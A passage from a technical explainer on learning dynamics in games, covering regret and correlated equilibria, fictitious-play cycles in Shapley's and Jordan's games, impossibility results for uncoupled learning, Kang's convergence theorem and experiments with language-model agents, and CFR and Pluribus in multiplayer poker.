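If the first player's average regret is at most a, no fixed strategy would have earned it more than v + a. A fixed strategy x would have earned xᵀAȳ on average, because its payoff against a series of strategies is the same as its payoff against their average. Therefore

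maxₓ xᵀAȳ ≤ v + a.

If the second player's average regret is at most b, the same reasoning gives

minᵧ x̄ᵀAy ≥ v − b.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes v:

maxₓ xᵀAȳ − minᵧ x̄ᵀAy ≤ a + b.

The left-hand side is the total exploitability of the average strategies, meaning the first player's possible gain from switching plus the second player's. Neither gain can be negative, so neither can exceed a + b, and the average strategies form an (a + b)-Nash equilibrium. (For a game tree, the average at each information set must give more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach it.)

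This proof works for any two learning rules that keep regret small. The players don't have to use the same rule or know that they are looking for an equilibrium.

### Where the proof breaks down

Suppose now that two players' payoffs need not add up to zero. Let vᵢ be what player i actually earned on average, and let uᵢ(x̄, ȳ) be what it would earn if both players drew independently from their average strategies. Then the amount player i could gain by departing from the average strategies is

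gainᵢ = regretᵢ + vᵢ − uᵢ(x̄, ȳ).

In a zero-sum game, the differences vᵢ − uᵢ(x̄, ȳ) for the two players add up to zero, so the total gain equals the total regret. In a general-sum game, both differences can be positive, because the players may have coordinated over time and drawing independently from their average strategies does not preserve that coordination.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob eat together every evening, alternating between the Italian restaurant she prefers and the Thai restaurant he prefers. Alice earns 2 at the Italian, 1 at the Thai and 0 if she eats alone, so she averages 1.5. Always going to the Italian would have earned her an average of only 1, because Bob is there half the time, so she has no regret, and neither does Bob. But if each chose a restaurant independently, still going to each half the time, they would eat alone half the time and Alice would average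 0.75. She could then gain 0.25 by always going to the Italian, so their average strategies are not an equilibrium, even though neither has any regret.

The proof fails with three or more players, even if the game is zero-sum. A player's regret measures how much better a fixed strategy would have done against the combinations of actions the others actually played. If the others' choices were correlated, that strategy can do better or worse against independent draws from their average strategies.

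### What low regret does guarantee

If every player's average regret approaches zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definitions. If we pick a past round at random and treat each player's choice in it as a recommendation, the most a player could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead is its average regret.

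The market-entry game shows how different this can be from a Nash equilibrium. If the three agents take turns, so that exactly one enters each time, each agent earns an average of 1/3. It would have earned 0 by always staying out and −1/3 by always entering. A broker could arrange the same mix of outcomes by picking the entrant at random, so this mix is also a correlated equilibrium.

If each agent instead entered independently with probability 1/3, the other two would both stay out with probability 4/9. The expected payoff from entering would then be 4/9 − 5/9 = −1/9. Staying out gives 0, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

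When the agents take turns, each enters 33% of the time, close to the 29% in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, but exactly one agent enters each round. In the equilibrium, nobody enters 35% of the time, and two or three agents collide 21% of the time. An analyst who recorded only how often each agent entered would miss this difference and might conclude that the forecast was about right.

Learning agents don't need a broker to become coordinated like this. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the players all observe the same history, which naturally coordinates them, so their choices should not be expected to end up independent. Their other version of regret matching leads to the smaller set of correlated equilibria. In that version, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing k whenever it played j, and switches from j to k with a probability proportional to that regret.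 Neither version determines which equilibrium the agents approach. In the entry game, one agent might also learn to enter every time while the others stay out.

### Shapley's game

*Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gave the first example in which fictitious play fails. Two agents each choose option 1, 2 or 3. The first earns 1 if they choose the same option. The second earns 1 if it chooses 3 against 1, 2 against 3, or 1 against 2. All other payoffs are 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose every option a third of the time, which earns each of them 1/3 on average.

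Suppose both begin with option 1 and break ties in favour of the lower number. Fictitious play then goes as follows.

| First agent, second agent | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

In each of these outcomes, one agent earns 1 and the other could have earned more by choosing a different action. The second agent doesn't switch immediately, because it responds to its opponent's whole history of play. Once it switches, the first agent could earn more by switching, and after six switches they are back where they started.

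Runs also get longer in rock-paper-scissors, but each is only two rounds longer than the last, so a single run becomes a smaller and smaller share of the history. In Shapley's game, each run is eventually about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so the latest run makes up about 32% of all rounds so far, however long the agents have been playing. Each option's share of an agent's past choices therefore keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

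After the 76 rounds in the table, each agent's regret is 2/76, or about 0.026 per round, and still shrinking. But if the agents drew independently from their average strategies, the second could gain 0.24 by always choosing option 3. The record of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium but not to a correlated equilibrium. The first agent chose option 1 in 48 rounds and won 19 of them, and it would have won the other 29 by choosing option 3.

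Both agents also do better than in the Nash equilibrium. In each round, one agent or the other earns 1, and in the long run each averages between 0.41 and 0.59.

Shapley proved that the cycle occurs in a whole class of games whose payoffs are in a certain order, however the agents break ties. The starting strategies may matter more. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reproduces the cycle on a computer and argues that random starting strategies avoid it. However, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe the equilibrium of Shapley's game as unstable, with play that starts nearby spiralling towards the cycle.

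### Jordan's game

James Jordan found an example in 1993 in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 wins by matching player 3, and player 3 wins by not matching player 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses heads half the time and wins half the time.

Suppose all three start with heads. Player 3 is losing and changes to tails. Now player 2 no longer matches player 3, so it changes to tails, and then player 1 follows player 2. With all three on tails, player 3 is losing again, and the same sequence returns everyone to heads:

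HHH → HHT → HTT → TTT → TTH → THH → HHH

If ties go to heads, these outcomes last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 rounds, and the second visit to HHH lasts 33. The durations grow by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, and each player's share of heads eventually swings between 19% and 81%.

Two of the three players win in every round of the cycle, compared with an average of one and a half in equilibrium. Everybody loses in the two remaining outcomes, HTH and THT. An equilibrium forecast gives these a combined probability of one quarter, but they never occur. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a related family of games in which the payoffs on the cycle can exceed those in equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor.

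They also prove that such cycles can be stable under the replicator dynamic, in which players gradually shift probability towards actions that do better than average, as well as under a continuous-time version of fictitious play. A cycle is stable under both if the only profitable changes from outcomes on it lead to the next outcome on it. But *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) shows that learning in Jordan's game does settle at one half each if the players respond to their payoffs with enough randomness. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) recounts how the game was later used to prove that a broad class of learning rules cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium.

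### It is not a matter of two players against many

Shapley's example shows that fictitious play can fail to converge even with only two players. It does converge in potential games, which can have any number of players and in which a single shared score tracks every player's incentives. However, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence can take exponentially long.

In two-player general-sum games, fictitious play converges if one player has only two actions. It can fail to converge when each player has three, and *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) describes games of that size in which play is chaotic instead of settling into a cycle. Zero-sum payoffs guarantee convergence only when there are two players. For example, adding a dummy player to Shapley's game turns it into a three-player zero-sum game in which the original two players cycle exactly as before.

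### The average and the latest strategy

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the proof concerns the agents' average strategies, which can be quite different from what they play at any moment. After 900 rounds of fictitious play at rock-paper-scissors, both players' move frequencies are within about two percentage points of equilibrium, but both then play rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who noticed could beat them every time by playing paper.

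In gradient learning, each player repeatedly nudges its probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff. This can even move the players away from equilibrium. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they don't. Let u and v be the first and second players' probabilities of heads minus their probabilities of tails. The equilibrium is u = v = 0, and the first player's expected payoff is uv. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, u becomes u + 4ηv and v becomes v − 4ηu. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.05, the distance grows by about 2% per step. *Agentic Markets* (2025), which studies markets of learning agents, shows the resulting outward spiral. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

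A developer who deploys the final version of an agent trained by self-play is deploying its latest strategy, and would have to track the average strategy to benefit from the proof. Researchers have therefore looked for methods with last-iterate convergence, in which the latest strategy itself approaches an equilibrium. Regret matching+, a popular variant of regret matching, resets negative totals to zero after every round. (In the poker example, the player would have bluffed with probability 0.2 in round 3 instead of 0.25.) Regret matching+ often works better in practice, but according to *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026), its latest strategy fails to converge even in a game with three actions per player. Earlier remedies restart the learning from time to time or modify the payoffs. The 2026 paper proves that the latest strategy of another variant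 converges to a single Nash equilibrium without either remedy in every two-player zero-sum game given as a payoff table.

Outside zero-sum games, the frequencies of agents' actions can match an equilibrium exactly while their joint behavior does not. Suppose two agents want to meet at one of two street corners and both use fictitious play. In round 1 they go to different corners. Each then goes to where the other was, so they miss each other again. Now each has seen the other once at each corner, and if they break the tie by returning to their original corners, the pattern repeats. Both visit each corner half the time. Choosing corners independently at those frequencies is a Nash equilibrium in which they would meet in half the rounds on average, but under fictitious play they never meet. This example depends on how the agents break ties. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination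 Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives coordination games in which even the frequencies fail to converge, and shows that agents do learn to coordinate if they eventually forget the past and occasionally act at random.

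## Could a different learning rule always reach a Nash equilibrium?

In fictitious play, regret matching and gradient learning, each player uses its own payoffs and the other players' actions, but not the other players' payoffs. Game theorists call such learning rules uncoupled. Deployed agents mostly have to learn this way because they don't know the payoffs of other people's agents.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. They did not assume rationality, so the result holds however the rule moves players, even if it moves them towards worse actions.

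### Why players need each other's payoffs

One version of the proof uses Jordan's three-player game, in which player 3 wins by not matching player 1. In the game's only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

If player 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 for winning with heads, player 1 must choose heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, to keep player 3 indifferent. The other two still choose heads half the time. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 doesn't know.

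A rule that works in the new game must leave every player's strategy unchanged at that game's equilibrium. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1's strategy unchanged when everyone plays those strategies in the original game. This holds for any probability of heads close to one half that player 1 might use, because some small change to player 3's payoffs would make it player 1's equilibrium strategy. So as long as the others choose heads half the time, player 1 never corrects a small error in its own probability. The same reasoning applies to players 2 and 3.

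Let xᵢ be player i's probability of heads in the original game, and fᵢ the speed at which the rule changes it. At the equilibrium, each player's speed doesn't respond to that player's own error, so

∂f₁/∂x₁ + ∂f₂/∂x₂ + ∂f₃/∂x₃ = 0.

This sum is the rate at which a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium changes in volume. If play from all those points closed in on the equilibrium, the cloud would shrink and the sum would be negative. (The theorem covers rules that close in exponentially fast once they are near.)

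The proof needs only games whose payoffs are very close to those in Jordan's game, so the failure does not depend on exact payoff values. The failure does not apply to two-player zero-sum games because each player's payoffs are the negatives of the opponent's, so players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's.

Uncoupled rules such as regret matching can reach correlated equilibria in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

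### Searching at random

Players can get around the 2003 theorem if they randomise and remember recent play. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) give a simple rule for games that have a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. A player repeats their last action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and that action was a best response to the others'. Otherwise, the player chooses an action at random.

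Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes their action again. Until then, there is always some chance that they will reach that point within three rounds, so they eventually do with probability 1. The rule has to remember two rounds, since no uncoupled rule that looks only at the last round and doesn't change over time can do this in every game, as Hart and Mas-Colell prove.

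The rule can take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has a single pure equilibrium. If everyone chooses at random, they play the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024. This has to happen twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion.

To find a mixed equilibrium, the players choose at random until the last K rounds exactly repeat the K rounds before them. Each player then checks whether the frequencies with which it took each action in those K rounds are nearly a best response to the other players' frequencies. If this holds for every player, they can switch to drawing their actions independently with those frequencies. In the three-agent market-entry game, blocks of ten rounds would be long enough to find the approximate equilibrium in which each agent enters 30% of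 the time. But the probability that ten rounds of random play repeat the previous ten is only about one in a billion.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young pioneered rules of this general kind. Under one of their rules, players test hypotheses about how the others behave and pick a new hypothesis at random when a test fails. Play is close to equilibrium most of the time, but it repeatedly moves away and returns.

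Hart and Mas-Colell describe the key ingredient as "exhaustive experimentation". In Jordan's game, merely forbidding players to choose whichever action is currently worst prevents convergence. An agent trading with its owner's money would have to keep making choices it could see were bad, possibly for millions of rounds, and few owners would deploy it. An analyst also couldn't predict which equilibrium the search would find, except that it is more likely to be one in which players randomise a lot.

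### How much the players must tell each other

No uncoupled rule can avoid this slowness in every game. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) counts the bits that players must exchange to reach an equilibrium if each initially knows only its own payoffs. With n players and two actions each, the number grows exponentially with n in the worst case, for both pure and mixed equilibria.

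The proof for pure equilibria starts with two people, Ann and Ben. Each has a list of some of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of actions, and they want to know whether any combination is on both lists. Communication theorists have proved that, in the worst case, Ann and Ben must exchange 2ⁿ bits to find out.

Hart and Mansour turn the two lists into a game. Half the players are on Ann's side and half are on Ben's. If the combination the players choose is on Ann's list, everyone on her side earns 2. If it isn't, two of her players play matching pennies against each other for a prize of 1, so one of them always wants to switch. Ben's side works the same way. A combination is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. If the players could find a pure equilibrium, or establish that there was none, with fewer than 2ⁿ bits, Ann and Ben could simulate the players and compare their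 lists with that few bits too.

With 30 players, 2ⁿ is about a billion bits. Computers could send this over a network in seconds, but players who communicated only through their choices would need 36 million rounds. With 69 agents, as in Anthropic's office market, 2ⁿ bits would be about 74 million terabytes.

Restricting the class of games doesn't necessarily help. In some games, players who keep switching to better actions always end at a pure equilibrium, but the number of bits still grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2) when each player has four actions. Hart and Mansour also construct a probability distribution over games for which even the average number of bits is exponential.

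Players can reach a correlated equilibrium using a number of bits that is only polynomial in n, even though their payoff tables grow exponentially. The size of the tables therefore doesn't by itself explain why reaching a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many bits in the same games.

Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein extended the exponential bound to approximate equilibria. According to Deng and colleagues, the bound holds for some fixed ε above 0, even if the players may randomise their messages and a fraction ε of them can still gain more than ε by switching strategies.

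These results don't depend on any unproved assumption, unlike the lower bounds on computing time. They concern only the messages players exchange and allow every player unlimited computing power, so they would still hold if someone proved that P equals NP or refuted PPAD-ETH.

They assume that the payoffs have no short description. If each agent's aims fit on a page, as in Anthropic's market, the agents could send them to each other. They might not want to, since a seller who reveals the lowest price they would accept is likely to be paid only that. Even if the agents shared their aims, they would still have to compute an equilibrium.

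### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Even if the agents share their payoffs, so that their learning rule no longer has to be uncoupled, that isn't always enough for them to reach a Nash equilibrium. The impossibility theorem in the preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows this for every rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the players' current mixed strategies determine what they do next. The theorem does not cover rules that use chance or the history of play.

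The proof uses only one game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of mixed strategies. A rule that drew all starting points onto this loop would shrink a solid shape onto a ring without tearing it. This is topologically impossible, just as nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore end up somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium.

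Milionis and colleagues count a rule as convergent only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play can return to it with the help of tiny pushes, however small those pushes are. This definition excludes a rule that picks one equilibrium on the loop and heads straight for it, stopping if play meets another equilibrium on the way. Without pushes, play under that rule always ends at an equilibrium. But a tiny push could knock it off the equilibrium where it stopped and send it towards the chosen one, and more tiny pushes could carry it back along the loop, where every point is an equilibrium. The players could repeat this circuit forever, each time passing through points that are not equilibria.

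Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem depends on both this demanding standard and an unusual game. The game is degenerate, which means that numerical coincidences give players more best responses than usual. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and in those, a learning rule that heads straight for one equilibrium meets even this standard.

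Milionis and colleagues also prove a version of their result for ε-Nash equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09, which applies to a range of games and not only to those with coincidental payoffs. To pass their test, a learning rule's chain recurrent points must be exactly the set of all ε-Nash equilibria. A rule that always settled at one exact equilibrium would fail, even though it would be very useful for prediction. The result is therefore a much weaker obstacle to prediction than it might appear.

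In ordinary games, the main problem with heading straight for an equilibrium is that someone has to find it first. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable, and that if players could compute each step of an always-convergent rule in polynomial time, then P would equal PPAD and equilibria would be easy to compute. The conjecture is bold because it covers even rules that take exponentially many steps.

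They prove it for rules that move in a straight line. One step reveals the line, and a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. They also consider rules with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. Such a rule would turn finding an equilibrium into a search by repeated improvement, and most complexity theorists think PPAD-complete problems can't be turned into searches of that kind.

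The general conjecture is open. The usual kind of proof would treat the rule as a black box and use the steps it outputs to find an equilibrium. But the rule could begin by following a well-known formula extremely slowly, so that those steps provided no information that couldn't be computed without the rule.

### Learning to predict the other players

Bayesian learners start with beliefs about the others' strategies, update them during play, and choose the best response to what they expect. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they don't give probability zero to anything that can actually happen. Kang (2026) recounts this and the other main results in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*.

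The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose two agents play matching pennies repeatedly, and each believes the other is following some fixed pattern. Each agent's best response is to work out the pattern and beat it. But an agent that does this is adapting to its opponent, not following a fixed pattern, so both agents' beliefs are wrong. If they allow for opponents that adapt in this way, their best response becomes more complicated still.

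John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that players often cannot both keep a grain of truth and respond optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, and that this is possible except in a class called MM* games.

### A convergence theorem for language-model agents

Kang extends this work to language-model agents and concludes that they can approach a Nash equilibrium without any special training. The theorem applies to agents that play the same game with each other indefinitely and see every action. In the basic version, they also know the payoffs. In an extension, each agent learns about its own payoffs only through noisy samples, but has a finite list of possible payoff tables that includes the right one.

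The theorem excludes MM* games. In an MM* game, every player gets less by announcing an action and letting the others respond in their own interest than it can guarantee by responding to whatever strategies the others choose. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, a player who can respond to the opponent's mixed strategy can always average at least 0.5, but one who announces rock gets 0. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore MM*, and so is Shapley's game for the same reason. The theorem allows the market-entry game, because an agent that announces it will enter can expect the others to stay out.

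Kang also assumes that each agent considers a finite set of strategies its opponents might be using, that the true one is in the set, and that the agent eventually rules out all the others that would call for a different response. This is the hardest assumption to accept, because the opponent is also learning, so its true strategy includes the whole process by which it updates its beliefs and acts on them. A set of simple rules, such as "cooperate until the other player defects", would not normally include this process. Kang therefore comes close to assuming that the problem Nachbar identified does not arise.

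Finally, each agent must pick one strategy from its menu at random, with the probability it assigns to that strategy, and play a best response as if that guess were certain. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two guesses drawn this way would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10% loses at most 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, and the loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

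Kang cites evidence that language models update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way and act like samplers. But the evidence for Bayesian updating comes from stationary settings, where what the model is learning about doesn't change. An opponent that is still learning is a harder case because its behavior can change.

If all these conditions hold, the agents' play eventually stays close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. It also doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will approach, and repeated games usually have many. Patient players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it, as long as each player does better than what the others could force on them. In the repeated market-entry game, the agents could take turns, enter at random 29.3% of the time, or let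 the same agent enter every time.

### What the agents did in Kang's experiments

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, in five two-player games. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, one between sellers deciding when to run promotions, and one in which a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy it. Kang ran each game 20 times per method, for at least 200 rounds each time, and scored rounds 190 to 200.

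The model either chose an action directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, or used the sampling method from the theorem. In the sampling method, the model only had to pick the opponent's likely strategy from a menu. A program then simulated possible replies and chose the best one.

Kang first counted how often the players' actions matched either an equilibrium of the one-round game or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that the model choosing directly scored 0% in the product-quality game. This test is lenient because, in the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as matches, so players who tossed coins would score 50%.

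In a harder test, the prompt described a specific cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The sampling method followed the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the other methods never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the sampling method's score fell to 73–79%, while the others scored at most 15%.

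These results show that a model with the right scaffolding can play an equilibrium that someone has described to it. They are much weaker evidence that independently built agents would find one, because both players were copies of the same model with the same method and hint, and no game had more than two players.

### How often learning fails in random games

A single game in which learning fails to reach a Nash equilibrium is enough to prove the impossibility theorems, so they don't show how common failure is. To find out, researchers generate games with random payoffs and observe how learning agents behave.

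For a very simple learning rule, we can calculate how often play reaches an equilibrium. Suppose two agents have N actions each, all payoffs are independent random numbers, and the agents take turns switching to a best response. Each time an agent responds, there is a 1/N chance that its best action is the one it is already playing. If so, play has reached a pure equilibrium and stops. But the best action may be one that the agent played earlier and abandoned, in which case the agents repeat the same cycle forever. The chance of reaching an equilibrium falls from 87.5% with two actions each to about 48% with ten and about 17% with a hundred.

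More realistic rules can also fail to reach equilibrium. In 2019 Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer found that best-response cycles predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge in random two-player games. These cycles dominate when games are complicated and the players' interests conflict. A 2018 study by James Sanders, Farmer and Tobias Galla found that, in games with many actions, the range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Milionis and colleagues cite this study as evidence that chaos is typical.

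*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many more players than actions per player, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that rules of this kind cannot succeed in every game, but the 2023 result shows that failures are rare in this setting.

However, many games have no pure equilibrium to reach. In a game with n players, two actions per player and random payoffs, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of actions is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ, so games have one pure equilibrium on average. But when n is large, about 37% of games have none.

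## What happened when self-play was tried in multiplayer poker and Diplomacy?

The games people play differ from random tables of payoffs, and self-play often does better in them than any theorem guarantees. Most of the evidence comes from poker. Poker with three or more players is still zero-sum, but counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs regret matching at every information set, is no longer guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

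### Small games that can be checked

Measuring how close a set of strategies is to an equilibrium requires computing each player's best response, which is impractical in full-sized multiplayer poker. *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) therefore started with three-player versions of two tiny games. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a four-card deck, then plays a single round of betting in which one player may bet one more chip. Leduc poker has eight cards, two rounds of betting, raises, and a card that everyone can see.

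Abou Risk and Szafron ran CFR for 100 million rounds each on Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips per hand by switching from the resulting strategies. In Leduc poker, the three players could gain 0.119, 0.130 and 0.111 chips per hand. The second player could have cut an average loss of 0.196 chips per hand to 0.066. They concluded that CFR had found an approximate equilibrium of Kuhn poker but not of Leduc poker.

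Other researchers later cited Leduc poker as a game in which CFR fails, but the result has not held up. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, ran CFR on the same game 30 times. After only 10,000 rounds, no player in any run could gain more than 0.017. Even the 2010 figures look small on the usual scale, which is the range of possible payoffs. A player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand and win up to 26, so a gain of 0.13 is less than half a percent of that range.

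CFR does worse on games with random payoffs. In *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Ganzfried (2020) generated at least 10,000 games of each size, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and measured the most any player could gain by switching from the average strategies. The average results for games with ten actions per player were as follows.

| Type of game | CFR | Fictitious play |
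|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Two players, general-sum | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Three players | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Four players | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Five players | 0.064 | 0.043 |

The five-player games had 1,000 rounds of learning and the others 10,000. With three or more players, these errors are far below what any known fast algorithm can guarantee for every game. In the larger games, though, both algorithms end up further from equilibrium than they began. They start with every player choosing all ten actions equally often. With five players, each action's payoff is then an average of 10,000 random numbers, so all ten actions earn almost the same, and typically no player could gain more than about 0.006 by switching. *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization* (2022) reports closer approximations from a different starting point.

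Games with more economic structure were much easier. Ganzfried also tested five-player games from a standard collection, and both algorithms had average errors of about 0.00003 or less in games about price competition and sharing congested facilities. An analyst would learn more about whether self-play will find an equilibrium of a particular market by trying it and checking the result than by counting the players.

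### Avoiding mistakes

Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved a general result about CFR in multiplayer games. Under fairly mild conditions, CFR eventually stops choosing strictly dominated actions, which are actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

In two-player Kuhn poker, where the cards are a jack, a queen and a king, calling a bet with the jack or folding with the king is a mistake. Once the second player stops doing either, betting with the queen becomes a mistake for the first player, because the second player will call only with the king and otherwise fold. CFR also learns to avoid second-order mistakes like this one.

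Avoiding these mistakes can be enough to win. Gibson held a small tournament of two-player Kuhn poker between six programs, three of which played equilibrium strategies. A fourth avoided these mistakes and otherwise acted at random. It broke even against each equilibrium program and finished with the highest total because it won more from the two weakest. However, Ganzfried points out that only a very small fraction of actions in a game like Texas hold'em are dominated in this way, so Gibson's theorem cannot explain much of CFR's success there.

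The theorem also doesn't apply to the average strategy, which is the one that approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they meet and 0 if they miss each other, while an agent that stays at home earns 0.6. If they meet at one street corner on odd days and at another on even days, neither has any regret. But an agent that followed its average strategy would choose a corner at random and earn at most 0.5 whatever the other agent did, which is less than it would earn at home.

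Gibson therefore suggests using the latest strategy instead of the average when there are three or more players. In three-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, the latest strategy after five days of training did better than the average strategy after twenty days, and computing it took half the memory.

### Pluribus

CFR programs won three-player poker competitions against other programs. Abou Risk and Szafron's entries came first and second in 2009, and Gibson's won in 2012. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) presented Pluribus, which beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

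Pluribus first played against copies of itself, without any data from human games, to compute a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. It used a form of CFR that samples parts of the game tree instead of all of it, and a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands alike and allowed between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

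During a match, Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. In later rounds, it searched for a better strategy for its current situation, looking a limited distance ahead.

Such a search is harder with hidden information than in chess. A rock-paper-scissors program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time will rate all three options equally. It might then play rock every time, and a real opponent would soon start playing paper. Pluribus guarded against this by letting every player in its search choose among four ways of continuing the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting on the one it had, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

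Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. They measured winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and used a statistical technique to reduce the effect of luck on the results.

In the first format, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of thirteen. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 thousandths per hand (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20).

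Brown and Sandholm describe 48 as a very high win rate against players of this quality, but the estimate is imprecise, with a two-sided 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 97. Their one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, gave p-values of 0.028 for the first format and 0.014 for the second. Ferguson's loss alone was not statistically significant.

Pluribus's developers do not claim that it plays a Nash equilibrium. They say that their algorithms are not guaranteed to converge to one in games with more than two players, and that playing an equilibrium of such a game might not be wise even if someone could compute it. Their stated goal was a program that consistently beats people, whether or not its strategy fits any concept from game theory.

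### Why winning is not predicting

If the professionals had played exactly as Pluribus would have in their place, everyone would have broken even on average, because poker is zero-sum and the players take turns in each seat. If Pluribus really was winning, then, the professionals were playing differently. A large win rate is therefore evidence both that Pluribus's strategy is good and that it predicts its opponents' play poorly.

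Poker players traditionally regard it as a mistake to open a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Brown and Sandholm note that Pluribus did this far more often than professionals do. Someone who had used Pluribus's strategy to forecast how professionals play would have predicted too many of these bets.

How much a program wins also depends on who else is playing. Abou Risk and Szafron ran one tournament with seven programs for three-player hold'em, three of which ignored their cards. The program that won the most was a crude CFR program that could distinguish only better-than-average hands from worse-than-average ones. But in matches against just the two other CFR programs, it lost 0.098 big blinds per hand. A program's winnings against one group of opponents are a poor guide to how it will do against another, and an even worse guide to how close it is to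 equilibrium.

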